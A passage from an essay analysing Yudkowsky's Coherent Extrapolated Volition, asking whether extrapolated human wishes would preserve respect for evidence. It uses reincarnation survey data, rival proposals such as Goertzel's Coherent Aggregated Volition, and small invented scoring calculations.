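Yudkowsky considers a similar danger for kindness. Perhaps only 20% of people are nice, or would become nice when extrapolated, and that could be enough to account for all the famous examples of kindness. Ordinary selfishness would stop the other 80% from voting to send themselves to hell. But they might still approve a rule that anyone may do anything with their own computers, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. Yudkowsky expects this rule to pass because it wouldn't harm the majority. The 80% might also rewrite the procedure to leave out the 20%, or make sure the 20% grew up selfish too. He calls this "a real possibility" under CEV as he understands it.

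Suppose that only 20% of extrapolated people care for its own sake whether beliefs fit the evidence. The others would still reject false beliefs that lead to unsafe bridges. But they might agree to let schools teach whatever the pupils' parents find comforting, since this doesn't affect anything they care about. They might also raise the next generation, including the children of the 20%, not to care whether beliefs fit the evidence.

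Rationality is safer than kindness in one way, because even a selfish person has reason to want beliefs to follow the evidence when mistakes would hurt him. He gains a lot from knowing which mushrooms are poisonous, but little from being fair to people who can't hurt him.

The danger is greater if the mistake harms someone else, as when a parent treats a diabetic child with prayer instead of insulin. The child's safety may depend more on other people's kindness than on their love of evidence, since people who don't care about evidence for its own sake might still insist on insulin because they don't want the child to die. The two scenarios are therefore much worse together than either is alone.

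The 20% might not lose, because Yudkowsky's scoring rules give a determined minority a veto. But a selfish majority that clearly understood that it wanted to use its own computers as it liked would be harder to counter than one that was merely indifferent to evidence.

The 20% is an invented figure. Yudkowsky thought that most people probably have some wish to be better, because such wishes seem to him culturally universal, but he calls this "worthless reasoning" because the people who appear in history books are not a fair sample. Estimates of how many people value evidence are open to the same bias, since people who write long essays about rationality are unusually fond of evidence. The critics who expect too few people to love evidence do not offer measurements in these debates either.

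To be useful, a survey would have to ask people separately about their own beliefs and other people's, because someone can think her own beliefs should follow the evidence without wanting a rule about anyone else's. It would have to ask how people wish they reasoned, since someone can fall short of her own standard and wish she did better, and for CEV that wish matters more than how she reasons now. It would also have to find out how strongly people object, and whether they object to evidence itself or to the experts who claim to speak for it.

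Even a perfect survey would record only what Yudkowsky calls "ground zero", people's actual decisions before any extrapolation. If 90% of people rejected the evidence rule today, the objection would gain some support, because more people would have to change their minds under extrapolation. But that result would not prove that they would still reject the rule after extrapolation.

### Making it come out "right"

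Yudkowsky refuses to alter the procedure to guarantee that kindness wins, and his reasons apply equally to guaranteeing that respect for evidence wins. Extra rules make the AI more complicated and give the programmers more chances to make a mistake. They might also rule out a future that made more sense than the programmers realized. He says that someone who tampers with CEV until it gives the "right" answer may as well abandon it, since they evidently have the answer already and do not need to ask humanity.

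Yudkowsky defends this further against a questioner who thinks that some rights should hold whatever the majority wants. He replies that the AI can learn about such a right only from the people who believe in it, because it isn't written down anywhere else. If most of extrapolated humanity doesn't share the belief, the AI may not uphold the right. He asks whether the questioner would want to be bound by a small minority's idea of a right if he didn't share it. A person who wants to protect evidence has to answer the same question about a minority that wants to protect faith.

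Yudkowsky also argues that when a critic imagines a future in which people disregard evidence and is repelled by it, her standard comes from a human mind. CEV is supposed to consult the values behind that reaction. If other people would also be repelled once they understood such a future, the AI should discover this and avoid that future. If only she would be repelled, she is asking for her own taste to prevail over everyone else's.

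This reply is convincing against a programmer who keeps adjusting CEV until she likes the result, but less so against one who adds a single requirement beforehand and gives a reason for it. Programmers already put requirements into CEV when they chose to ask what people would want if they knew more, rather than if they prayed more. Yudkowsky can say that knowledge and clear thinking are needed to ask the question properly, whereas a rule about how future people should form beliefs would answer it for them. That difference is real, and it counts against adding the evidence rule.

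But Yudkowsky himself departs from that position. He allows the programmers to halt an AI whose results they cannot accept: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." If the first attempt fails, he suggests they might extrapolate an idealized generic human with an initial push toward altruism, or an imaginary civilization of people from the "99% niceness bracket". Both start with a bias toward kindness. It is hard to see why a push toward altruism would be acceptable on the second attempt if a push toward honesty about evidence would amount to taking over the world.

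He also says he would refuse to help people do some things even if they coherently wanted to, and that it would be proper for a CEV to refuse too. So he doesn't treat agreement as sufficient in every case. His better argument is for humility. He avoids writing a bill of rights because he could get it wrong, and people who love evidence should expect to make mistakes too. For example, a badly worded rule could require a dying man to hear his exact chances of survival every morning.

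The reply offers little protection against mistakes that people wouldn't later regret. Yudkowsky relies on people's future regret to correct errors: "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". People who had gradually lost interest in evidence would not scream. A commenter on *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* imagines humans designing a paradise for dogs. The designers remove the dogs' wish to dominate one another, even though being top dog is one of the things a dog most wants. The commenter thinks the dogs probably wouldn't complain afterward. Another commenter warns against confusing what they wouldn't complain about with what they would willingly choose.

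CEV has some defense here because it begins with people alive now, many of whom would object to such a change if they foresaw it. But their objection counts only if it survives their own extrapolation, and the critic doubts that it would.

### Needing evidence for something else

The argument so far has been about whether people value respect for evidence in itself. Most people also need it to get other things, so it may have much wider support.

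Fred's boxes show why. Suppose the diamond is worth V to him and is equally likely to be in either box. He can expect V/2 if he guesses and gets V if he knows where it is, so knowing is worth V/2 to him. The same would be true of any other prize he valued at V, such as a ticket to a shrine or medicine for his daughter. People who agree on nothing else can all want to know which box to open. For the same reason, people could strongly agree on a rule that courts and hospitals follow the evidence, even if hardly any of them valued evidence for its own sake.

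*Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), a rival proposal for choosing an AI's goals, treats the AI's own reasoning along these lines. It separates building an AI that pursues its goals rationally, given the information it has, from deciding what those goals should be, so the AI's rationality doesn't depend on anyone voting for it. A commenter on *Troubles with CEV Part1* makes a related point about people, arguing that anyone who tries to reason out what they really want has shown a commitment to rationality and can hardly complain if the search makes them more rational. But rationality could guide the whole search and still be missing from its recommendations. For example, a person may reason carefully and conclude that she would be happier if she reasoned less.

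Fred also places no value on his guess itself. Some beliefs are a comfort, and people who follow the evidence may lose them. If B is the comfort that someone can expect to lose, then finding out is worth

V/2 − B

When Fred looks for his daughter's medicine, V is very large and B is close to zero. For the widow who expects to see her husband again, B is large, and V is zero if nothing she does depends on whether she is right. In that case, evidence can only make her worse off. Practical needs therefore protect people's regard for evidence well where mistakes would do serious harm, but hardly at all where a false belief is harmless and pleasant.

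A powerful AI could move many more beliefs into the harmless group. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* observes that hunting matters less to people who can buy meat in a supermarket, and argues that curiosity would suffer similarly if people no longer had to figure things out for themselves. In the comments, the post's author asks what a Nobel Prize in economics would be worth once the AI had learned everything about economics. If the AI also rescued people from the results of their bad guesses, V would fall for almost every question, and people would rarely need evidence.

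Several commenters think the AI would anticipate this. If people need real problems to solve, a helpful AI would leave some unsolved or stop taking requests. One suggests it could refuse to solve problem A until humanity had solved problem B without help. The author objects that these problems would be artificial, because people would merely be choosing to solve them the slow way. That may spoil the pleasure of discovery for him, but it would not necessarily make evidence useless, because a wrong answer to problem B would still have consequences if the AI really refused to help.

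Yudkowsky's own guesses also leave people with work to do. He imagines a world with a few background rules that people can learn, predict and use. He wants an AI that will "shut up and help", without arguing with people or showing them its reasoning, so that they keep inventing their own philosophies. People in such a world would still sometimes open the wrong box and miss the diamond. But he offers this as a nice place to live and deliberately keeps it out of the initial dynamic, so humanity's extrapolated wishes could just as well lead to a world in which every box has a diamond.

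## Why a belief such as reincarnation could win agreement

An AI that could put a diamond in every box could also make some comforting beliefs come true, such as reincarnation, the belief that people live again in this world after they die. A critic of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) could argue that many people would like another life and hardly anyone would object, so people's preferences might converge on rebirth. If their preferences didn't also converge on respect for evidence, the AI would promote rebirth and neglect evidence, even though nobody had shown that reincarnation happens.

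That argument runs together several attitudes that CEV would treat differently.

### Believing it, wanting it and asking for it

A retired bus driver in Colombo might believe that he will be reborn and like the idea, because he would enjoy starting life again with healthy knees. He could also believe it and dread it, since many Hindus and Buddhists see repeated birth as something to escape. His daughter might think that death is the end but wish it weren't.

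Asking an AI to make rebirth happen goes further than believing in it, and Nimal has no reason to ask as long as he thinks it will happen naturally.

Suppose that people are not reborn, and that the AI corrects Nimal's belief. If he gives money to the temple only to earn a better next life, he would presumably stop. But his wish to live again doesn't depend on believing that he will. The correction might even strengthen it, because he has learned that he can't count on something he was looking forward to.

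Yudkowsky's story of Fred and Steve contains a similar case. Fred hopes to outgrow his hatred by becoming a celestial being of pure energy, but such beings are only a myth that his people believe. His wish to be free of hatred keeps growing for years after he learns this, so the AI counts the wish and ignores the myth. Fred's case is easier than Nimal's because a person can stop hating without becoming pure energy. Nimal wants what his myth promised, so somebody would have to build it.

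A powerful AI might be able to bring about a kind of reincarnation by recording a person's memories and character and giving them to a new body after the person dies. Philosophers disagree about whether the result would be the same person, and knowing more facts might not settle the question. The question would trouble some Buddhists less than others, because they think a chain of mental causes connects one life to the next without any fixed self.

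Asking for reincarnation would also be no more ambitious than changes Yudkowsky considers. In his example, one of the world's present background rules is that people age, weaken and die, and he would prefer the opposite. "When you die, you start again" would be the same kind of rule.

Nimal's preference also suggests that fewer people would wish for reincarnation if nobody had to die. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* argues that wishes depend on circumstances. Nimal may want a second life mainly because he never saw much of the world in this one, and a few extra centuries of life might satisfy him.

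If the AI granted the wish, people would be reborn, and anyone who believed in rebirth from then on would be right. So the example does not show directly that CEV would make people irrational. It would be more worrying if people preferred keeping the belief to having the AI make it true. A better-informed Nimal, who knows that death is the end, might decide that the old man is happier not knowing. If enough people's extrapolated selves felt the same way, the AI would find a widely shared wish to leave a false belief alone.

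### Comfort, harm and creed

An idea doesn't have to be true for people to agree on it. It helps if the idea comforts them, and rebirth eases both the fear of death and grief for other people. It also helps if the idea harms few others. If Nimal is reborn, his neighbor can still choose not to be, though a child who grew up with Nimal's memories might object, and so might people who had to share a crowded planet with him. Agreement is also easier if people of many religions can accept the idea without giving up their own religion, which researchers can partly check with surveys.

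*Believing in Spirits and Life After Death Is Common Around the World* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) reports Pew Research Center surveys in 36 countries, mostly from early 2024. In 35 of these countries, Pew asked about reincarnation, defined as the belief that "people will be reborn in this world again and again". The median share who believed in it was 33%. The table compares this with the share who said there is definitely or probably life after death.

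| Country | Reincarnation | Life after death |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 66% | 80% |
| Sri Lanka | 62% | 67% |
| India | 48% | 43% |
| Chile | 44% | 67% |
| Japan | 40% | 47% |
| United States | 31% | 70% |
| Indonesia | 17% | 85% |
| Sweden | 12% | 38% |
| Turkey | 9% | 84% |
| Median of 35 countries | 33% | 64% |

The highest figure comes from Kenya, where most people are Christian. More than half of the Christians in Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana told Pew that they believe in reincarnation, compared with 27% in Brazil and 10% in Sweden. In Sri Lanka, 70% of Buddhists and 63% of Hindus believe in it, but so do 47% of Christians. In the same survey, 42% of Israeli Jews said they believe in it (The Times of Israel, *58% of Israeli Jews believe in afterlife, 42% in reincarnation*). So the belief spreads well beyond the religions that teach it. Evans and colleagues also found no strong connection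 between believing in reincarnation and how important religion is to a person.

Belief in reincarnation also persists among the young. In 10 countries, adults under 35 are more likely to believe in it than those aged 50 and over. In Argentina, about half of the younger group and a third of the older group believe in it. Nigeria is the only country where the older group is clearly more likely to believe, by 63% to 47%.

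Still, a third of people is far from the strong agreement that CEV requires. Belief in life after death, a vaguer idea, is much more common, and more people hold it than believe in reincarnation in every country except India. (Pew did not define "life after death", and some Indians may not have thought of rebirth as an example.) Even people without a religion often believe in it. ThePrint's *Religious 'nones' on rise, many believe in afterlife* reports Pew figures showing that at least 20% of them did in each of 22 countries, and at least half did in seven.

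An AI looking for agreement might therefore find more of it on something like "death should not be the end" than on rebirth. A Kenyan Christian, an Indian Hindu and a Peruvian with no religion could each understand that in their own way. Goertzel and Pitt (2012) suggest a roughly similar approach in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. Their "Coherent Blended Volition" would deliberately combine the most essential elements of different views into one harmonious whole, which is meant to differ from an average. They say the people involved must agree that enough of what is essential to them has survived. A promise of some further life, with the details left open, might pass that test with people who disagree about heaven.

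Pew's figures are seriously limited as evidence for this argument because Pew asked what people believe, not what they want. Some of the 67% who did not say they believe in reincarnation may, like Nimal's daughter, wish it were true, and some believers may hope for release from it. The survey shows that the idea is familiar and acceptable to many kinds of people, but it doesn't measure how many would ask an AI to provide reincarnation.

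### Heavens that leave people out

Heaven could rival reincarnation in winning agreement if everyone were allowed in. Agreement is harder when one group's hope includes a bad ending for another. Suppose two faiths each expect paradise for their own members and eternal punishment for everyone else. Members of each faith have an overwhelming reason to oppose the other's wish, and people who belong to neither oppose both. People's wishes overlap only on paradise, so the AI could offer that but not the punishment.

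Many believers seem to prefer only the pleasant half of a doctrine. Evans and colleagues report that 67% of Americans believe in heaven and 55% in hell, so at least 12% believe in heaven but not hell. A strict believer may reply that a heaven without conditions is not the heaven his faith describes.

Agreement on its own favors gentle doctrines over harsh ones, whichever is true, so a simple vote could reject a true doctrine because people found it unpleasant. CEV has some protection against this, because people who knew that hell was real would want very much to avoid it. Yudkowsky makes the general point with the Pnakotic Manuscripts, a scripture from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. He says that if they really are the source of all goodness, CEV would protect the values of people who accept them, because extrapolation would lead everyone else to accept them too.

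But knowing the facts protects people only on questions of fact. If there is no afterlife, rebirth, a heaven for everyone and a heaven for the few are only things an AI might build. People would choose among them by what they like and what they can tolerate in others, and rebirth has an advantage because it condemns nobody.

### Why the idea comes easily

Psychologists have tried to explain why people in such different places accept life after death. In a 2002 experiment, Jesse Bering told university students about a man who dies instantly in a car crash, and asked what the dead man could still feel, want or know. The students found it easier to say that his hunger had stopped than that his love for his wife had. Even some who said the mind ends at death gave answers that implied otherwise, including one who reasoned that the dead man would now know there is no afterlife.

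Bering thinks this happens because nobody has ever experienced having no experience. When people try to imagine being dead, they imagine being somewhere, awake.

In studies published in 2015, Claire White, who studies the psychology of religion, asked people which of several candidates was most likely to be a dead person reborn. Each candidate resembled the dead person in one way. People tended to choose a candidate who shared a particular memory with the dead person or had the same distinctive mark on the body. Most participants had also accepted that reincarnation moves a mind into a new body, in which case a mark on the old body should hardly matter.

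White's result bears on how an AI might grant the wish. A child with three of Nimal's memories and a scar on the right knee might persuade Nimal's whole family that he had come back. If the AI aimed only to satisfy the family, it could produce such a child and do nothing more, and Nimal would have gained nothing.

These experiments help explain why people find it easy to imagine a mind that outlives its body, but not why 70% of Sri Lanka's Buddhists believe in reincarnation and only 17% of its Muslims do. Both groups presumably find death equally hard to imagine, so what people learn from their parents and teachers must matter a great deal.

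More schooling does not reliably remove the broader belief in life after death either. Evans and colleagues found that people with more education are more likely to hold this belief in eight countries, most of them in Latin America, and less likely to hold it in the United States, the Netherlands and Israel. They found no clear pattern in most of the other countries. CEV would give people far more than schooling, but critics can cite these results as one reason to doubt that a few more facts would end the belief.

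### When agreement comes from a shared bias

Belief in some kind of survival after death is widespread, even among peoples who did not copy it from each other, such as Kenyans and Sri Lankans. If Bering is right, their beliefs share a source, which is the way human minds imagine death. Their agreement would then be no stronger evidence for survival than one person's belief.

Probability theory makes this precise. Evidence changes the odds of a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false:

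new odds = old odds × P(intuition | minds survive) / P(intuition | minds end)

Suppose that people would have the intuition 90% of the time whether or not reincarnation is true. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so the intuition does not change the odds, and neither would asking another billion people with the same kind of mind. The belief could still be true, since a biased mind can be right by luck. But a defender of reincarnation needs evidence that is more likely if reincarnation is true than if it is false, such as a child who knows something about a dead stranger that she had no way of learning. Agreement among many people can make a claim more likely under some conditions, and an important one is that they form their judgments independently.

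CEV uses only people's wishes as input, so a shared bias would enter through those wishes. Such a bias is more dangerous in schemes that also combine people's beliefs.

*Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Ben Goertzel's alternative to Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), describes each person by a set of goals and beliefs together, because most goals make sense only in the light of certain beliefs. The AI then searches for a single set that does well on four criteria: logical consistency, compactness, similarity to the sets people already have, and evidence for its beliefs. Belief in reincarnation would do well on similarity in Sri Lanka and badly on evidence. Whether the final set included it would depend on how much each criterion counts, which Goertzel leaves open. He wants a bias toward factual correctness but would not let it override people's attitudes in every case, because he thinks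 it is hard to tell how someone who had built a life around a false belief would react to the truth.

If a shared bias produces the resemblance, this scheme gives a belief more weight without any additional evidence for it. Removing unpopular wishes creates a related problem. Goertzel and Pitt give the example of Bob, who often longs to kill all Martians but deeply wants to be nonviolent. CEV would leave out the killing because Bob aspires to lose the desire, whereas Goertzel's scheme would leave it out because few people share it and it doesn't fit a compact description of human values. Goertzel's reason works well enough in this case, but it could also exclude a love of evidence if that were uncommon, even if the people who had it would never disown it.

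### People who would refuse

Rebirth is less harmless than the argument requires. Many religious people firmly reject reincarnation, and not only because they doubt it happens. Islam and most forms of Christianity teach that people live once and then face God's judgment. An AI that offered them a second life on earth might seem to be offering a way to avoid that judgment.

The survey gives some idea of how many people could feel this way. In Turkey 9% of people believe in reincarnation, and in Sweden 12%, but those who don't probably have different attitudes in the two countries. Since 84% of Turks believe in life after death, most of those who reject reincarnation must have some other idea of what happens to the dead. Only 38% of Swedes believe in life after death, and only 7% say that religion is very important to them. The AI's plan might appall a devout Turk but not bother a typical Swede.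 Muslims are among the groups least likely to believe in reincarnation, even where many of their neighbors do. In India, 21% of Muslims believe in it, compared with about half of Hindus.

Some of the strongest opposition could come from people who believe in reincarnation. For a Buddhist monk who has spent his life trying to end the cycle of birth and death, an AI that kept everyone in it would be a catastrophe. This is another reason not to treat Pew's 33% as support for the wish.

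Making rebirth optional would satisfy the monk, who could decline it. It would do less to satisfy a mother who thinks her children's souls depend on their declining it too. If her religion is mistaken about this, her opposition would matter only if she still objected after CEV corrected the belief.

### An invented score

A small calculation shows how much depends on opposition. All the figures in it are invented. Imagine 100 people, and describe the strength of each person's feeling by a number between 0 and 1. Since Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier to counter agreement than to create it, count opposition twice:

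score = support − 2 × opposition

Thirty people favor rebirth at strength 0.9 and another 40 at strength 0.4, while 10 oppose it at strength 0.3. The remaining 20 don't care.

support: 30 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.4 = 43

opposition: 10 × 0.3 = 3

score: 43 − 2 × 3 = 37

15 people favor a rule that public bodies follow the evidence at 0.9 and 35 favor it at 0.3, 30 are against it at 0.5, and 20 again don't care.

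support: 15 × 0.9 + 35 × 0.3 = 24

opposition: 30 × 0.5 = 15

score: 24 − 2 × 15 = −6

Fifty people want the evidence rule and only 30 oppose it, but its score is still negative because most of its supporters hardly care. If we count opposition once instead, rebirth scores 40 and the evidence rule scores 9. An AI that promoted anything with a positive score would then keep the rule.

The evidence rule survives as long as the AI multiplies opposition by less than 24 / 15, or 1.6. Rebirth would survive any multiplier up to about 14. Yudkowsky never gave a number, so a programmer choosing between 1.5 and 2 would decide, perhaps without realizing it, whether the evidence rule survives. The programmer would also have to decide what score counts as strong agreement, and 9 might not be enough.

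The result for rebirth depends just as much on the assumption that hardly anyone objects. If 25 people opposed it at strength 0.8 because of their religion, instead of 10 people opposing it mildly, support would still be 43, but opposition would rise to 20.

| Wish | Support | Opposition | Score, opposition counted twice | Score, opposition counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebirth, few objectors | 43 | 3 | 37 | 40 |
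| Rebirth, firm religious objectors | 43 | 20 | 3 | 23 |
| Evidence rule | 24 | 15 | −6 | 9 |

Rebirth still has more support than the evidence rule, but 3 is hardly enough to justify redesigning death. The critic's example therefore works only if most religious opponents either object mildly or change their minds once they know more.

The comparison is also unfair to the evidence rule, because it sets an optional benefit against a rule that binds everyone. If the AI made rebirth compulsory, the monk and many others would oppose it. If the evidence rule only allowed people to follow the evidence when they wanted to, its 30 opponents would have little reason to object. If the strength of each objection fell to 0.1, the rule would score 24 − 2 × 3 = 18, with opposition counted twice. But a rule that weak could not settle whether a clinic may advertise a remedy that failed its trials, because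 the clinic's owner could choose not to follow the evidence.

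## Whether "if we knew more" protects rationality

Most of the clinic's customers want its remedy because they think it works. If they knew it had failed its trials, they would stop wanting it, and the AI would never have to weigh their wish against anyone else's. A defender of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) can say the same about reincarnation or any other popular false belief. The AI corrects people's beliefs while working out what they want, and only then looks for agreement among their preferences, so false beliefs don't affect the result.

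### Correction before counting

Yudkowsky describes an ideal for the AI to approximate, in which it upgrades each person's mind in several steps. The AI would add new knowledge, have the person think for a year, and see what their opinion was after fifty years of growing up. Suppose 80 of the clinic's 100 customers want it to keep selling the remedy, 70 because they think it cures them and 10 because they like the taste. After the upgrades, the 70 no longer think it cures them, so only the 10 still want it.

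A person can keep a wish after losing the belief it came with. Fred still wishes to be free of hatred after he stops believing in celestial beings of pure energy, and the AI relies on that wish when it disregards his plan to kill Steve. Yudkowsky calls this a medium-distance volition, meaning Fred would need a long education before he agreed with it. Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely modified their own minds, Fred's later regret would seem as straightforward as regret over choosing the wrong box.

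Fred is a convenient example, though, because Yudkowsky invented both him and the forecast of how he would change. A different Fred might lose interest in kindness once he learned that it would not turn him into pure energy. Or he might love the myth and want his people to keep teaching it to their children, even though he knew it was false. Correcting his beliefs would not remove that wish, because the wish doesn't depend on a false belief.

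Yudkowsky put the idea more generally in a 2008 post, *The Meaning of Right*. He says that when two people argue about what is right, each is estimating what they would come to believe if they knew every empirical fact and had a million years to think. He thinks their final positions might be much closer than their current ones, but also that they might not be. He adds that a person's sense of right includes what they count as an argument. So the AI supplies the facts, but people judge them by their own standards. A man who thinks loyalty to his brother outranks evidence would start the million years with that conviction.

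More knowledge could weaken support for a general rule that beliefs should follow the evidence. Such a rule is most useful to people who can't tell in advance which of their mistakes will hurt them. A fully informed adviser would know that a widow's belief that she will be reunited with her dead husband will never do any harm, and that her neighbor's faith in a remedy will kill him, so she could recommend leaving the widow alone and correcting the neighbor. She might still want a general rule for people who don't have her knowledge, though less so if an AI rescued them from their dangerous mistakes.

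The AI makes all these corrections only in its model, so the real customers still believe in the remedy. If the AI stops the clinic from selling it, they will feel that somebody has taken away their medicine. Critics have asked whether people would be miserable in a world built for their better-informed selves. One answer is that those selves would foresee the misery and want the AI to go slowly. For example, it could let someone open the wrong box and then show them the right one, unless the wrong box contained something deadly.

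Yudkowsky expects people's direct votes to eventually replace the AI's models of them, once people know enough that their decisions no longer conflict with their volitions. That requires people to learn much of the knowledge included in those models. If they never get better at weighing evidence, the AI will have to keep relying on the models.

### When people refuse correction

One clause of the definition might let people protect a false belief. The AI is supposed to extrapolate people's wishes "as we wish that extrapolated". Yudkowsky explains that the AI should ask whether Fred wants a particular desire to count before it asks what kind of AI Fred's volition would choose. This helps a man who is ashamed of his hatred, because he can ask for it not to count. But suppose Agnes, who is devout, considers doubt a temptation. She says that to work out her wishes, the AI must imagine an Agnes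 who never loses her faith.

If the AI obeys Agnes before it gives its model of her the facts, her belief is protected whether or not it is true. If it gives the model the facts first, the better-informed Agnes may have no faith left to protect. The 2004 text doesn't specify the order. A defender of CEV has to put the facts first, since otherwise "if we knew more" would apply only to people who were willing to know more.

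The Fred who refuses to consider box B is muddled because he would be indignant to find box A empty, and muddled opposition counts for less. Agnes may seem just as muddled, but her beliefs about the next life may never lead to a similar disappointment. She could refuse correction until she died without contradicting herself, so the muddle test mostly identifies beliefs that experience would have shown to be false anyway.

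A false belief could also make people refuse the whole procedure. Yudkowsky says people might not want "a mere machine without an immortal soul" to predict them, in which case the attempt should fail early, visibly and harmlessly. He doesn't say whether the AI would first correct what people believe about souls.

Some people would let the AI change a person's values only in ways that the present person approves. That is safe, but a committed racist would never approve a version of himself who had given up racism after learning more, and a devout person might be just as firm. A more promising suggestion is for the AI to stage an argument between the person's present and later selves. It would correct both selves' factual errors and forbid anything that either, knowing all the facts, would consider manipulation. Agnes could not shut out the facts in such an argument, but she might remain unconvinced,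 and then the AI would have to respect her answer.

A commenter under *CEV*, a LessWrong post by Stuart Armstrong, proposes two tests for a heroin addict's craving: whether the person would have wanted to lose it before the addiction took hold, and whether they would be glad if it disappeared and little else changed. A belief that forbids its own examination is hard to dislodge in a similar way, so the AI could apply both tests to Agnes's faith. The first test is useful if she converted as an adult, but not if she learned her religion before she could argue about it. The second is too easy to pass. Many people who lose their faith are glad they did, and so are many people who find one, so the AI might get approval for a change in either direction.

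### Searching for a procedure that finds agreement

The programmers might also end up with a procedure that corrects people less, because such a procedure finds agreement more easily. In Yudkowsky's sample rule for trying different procedures, the AI extrapolates far enough for people's medium-distance wishes to agree, without vetoes from their more distant selves. If that fails, it tries one other order of evaluation. If that fails too, it concludes that humanity doesn't seem to want anything.

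Such a search would favor leaving false beliefs alone if correcting them reduced agreement. Yudkowsky expects knowledge to increase agreement, and if he is right, the search will push the AI toward more correction. But if 80% of a town wants to build a shrine because they think it will prevent floods, learning that it won't could leave 30% of the town wanting the shrine, 25% wanting a dam, and 25% wanting to move to higher ground. A search that included a procedure with less correction would find agreement on the shrine and stop there.

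The sample rule doesn't offer ignorance as an option, but it does vary how far the AI extrapolates, which can affect which corrections count. A fact that a believer would take years to accept requires more extrapolation than the location of a diamond, so a setting that stayed close to people as they are might leave that fact out.

Yudkowsky sets three conditions besides keeping the search small and stopping at a satisfactory result. The search must be only for agreement, the procedure it finds must not force agreement among people who disagree, and a Last Judge must check that the answer makes sense.

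A small calculation shows why the number of options matters. Suppose each procedure has a 10% chance of finding agreement that isn't really there, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

two procedures: 1 − 0.9² = 19%

ten procedures: 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The other conditions do less to keep false beliefs out. If the programmers look only for agreement, they can't search for an outcome they like, but they also can't reject a procedure for leaving people's mistakes in place. The Last Judge could catch such mistakes only if he didn't share them. He is an ordinary, unextrapolated person, and if he believed in the shrine, agreement on building it would make sense to him. The programmers could avoid most of this problem by giving people the same full information in every procedure they tried.

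### Predicting how a believer would react

Even an AI that knew all the facts would have to predict what people would want after learning them. Goertzel expresses doubts about such predictions in *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, responding to Roko Mijic, another writer on AI goals, who had suggested that a superintelligence should revise any preference that rests on a false belief.

Goertzel points out that a person's reaction to the truth depends on how the people around them react. If Nimal, the retired bus driver, learned on his own that nobody is reborn, he might grieve for a month and then take up fishing. But if everyone at his temple learned it on the same day, they might reinterpret the doctrine together and become more devoted than before. The outcome could depend on who spoke first. Goertzel thinks minds and societies may be too chaotic for even a superintelligence to predict these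 reactions.

He also thinks there may be many possible future Freds. If the AI averages them, its answer may depend on which kind of average it uses. Yudkowsky's AI would treat this as spread and leave Fred's options open. That prevents the AI from acting on a bad guess about Nimal, but Nimal's corrected wishes may then not count for much. If most believers were as unpredictable as Nimal, correcting them would remove support for false beliefs without adding much support for anything else.

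Goertzel then retells the story of Fred and Steve as a love story. Fred says he wants to marry Susie because she is smart and sexy. He also believes that sex appeal is never a good reason to marry, and he hopes to become a being of pure energy who feels no lust. The AI finds that Susie reminds him of his mother, predicts that he would be disgusted if that attraction faded, and concludes that he doesn't really want to marry her.

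The reasoning is the same as in the murder case, but most people would find it much more intrusive here. Perhaps readers accept the AI's conclusion about Steve because they disapprove of murder rather than because they trust the AI to say what Fred wants. Critics of superstition may likewise welcome an AI that corrects it because they like the result, and might object if the same method overruled one of their own choices.

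Goertzel adds that part of being Fred is finding out for himself that he doesn't love Susie in the right way. If the AI decides this for him and arranges his world accordingly, Fred loses the chance to discover his own mistake, so Goertzel's complaint is partly a defense of rationality.

Goertzel has also tried correcting beliefs by computer, using a reasoning system called PLN. He started with beliefs that contradicted one another and replaced them one at a time with beliefs that fit the rest better. The system sometimes ended with beliefs very different from the original ones, even when a consistent set existed that was close to the original.

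The clinic's remedy shows how this could happen. A customer believes that the remedy works, that it failed its trials, and that trials are a good way to test medicines. She could restore consistency by giving up her belief in the remedy. But if she gives up her trust in trials instead, she may then have to revise what she believes about vaccines, painkillers and her doctor. Each revision makes sense given the one before, but by the end she no longer believes in testing medicines.

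Goertzel says that his experiments differ slightly from CEV. One difference in CEV's favor is that its AI knows which of the customer's three beliefs is false and can correct that one first. The AI still has to predict what she will do next. After learning that the remedy is useless, she may become more careful about evidence or decide that nobody who sells medicine is honest.

### The order of arguments

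A commenter called Marcello raised a related objection during discussions of Yudkowsky's ethics on LessWrong. People's conclusions may depend on the order in which they hear arguments, and even on their mood. If so, there might be no single answer to what someone would think after hearing every argument. An AI could lead the same person to very different values by presenting the same arguments in different orders.

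A human brain can't hold everything a superintelligence knows, so the AI has to choose what to tell its model of a person and in what order. Someone who first hears a hundred stories about kind strangers may end up caring more about other people than someone who first hears a hundred stories about swindlers. Respect for evidence could depend just as much on the order. A student who starts with the eradication of smallpox will probably think better of scientists than one who starts with the doctors who recommended cigarettes.

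One commenter replied that people who knew more would also know that their values can depend on which speaker they heard first. The commenter guessed that most people would dislike this and keep reflecting until they reached a position that didn't change with the order.

The reply is a reasonable guess, but it assumes that people care about something close to epistemic rationality, enough to mind that an accident produced their opinions. A man who thinks Providence sent him the right preacher at the right moment may not mind, even if he knows that another preacher would have converted him to another faith. The reply works best for people who already want their beliefs to be based on reasons, and the worry is that too few people do.

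The AI could help by trying the arguments in many orders and keeping only the conclusions that came up in nearly all of them. Ten arguments can come in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, so it would have to test a sample or find a shortcut. This fits Yudkowsky's rule that the AI acts only on what coheres. Conclusions about bridges and brakes would probably survive any order. Conclusions about how much comfort is worth compared with truth seem more likely to vary, and if they did, the AI would not act on them.

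Other defenders accept that the outcome might depend on chance. For example, a thousand copies of a thoughtful person might live together comfortably and discuss what the AI should do until a large majority supports a plan. A slightly different group might choose a different plan, but a defender could be happy with either. This is a fair reply to the objection that CEV is useless unless it has exactly one answer. But someone who wants respect for evidence to survive also needs assurance that nearly all such groups would keep it.

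### Where a person could become wise

Another problem concerns the world in which the extrapolated person grows up. One critic of CEV imagines a history in which people invented machine learning while they still took it for granted that the planets decide human fates. Researchers there build an AI to carry out CEV. It models a person, lets the model live for a very long time in a simulated world, and then asks it what to do. While building the simulated world, the researchers notice that it doesn't reproduce the planets' supposed influence. They assume they have made an error and adjust the simulation until it does.

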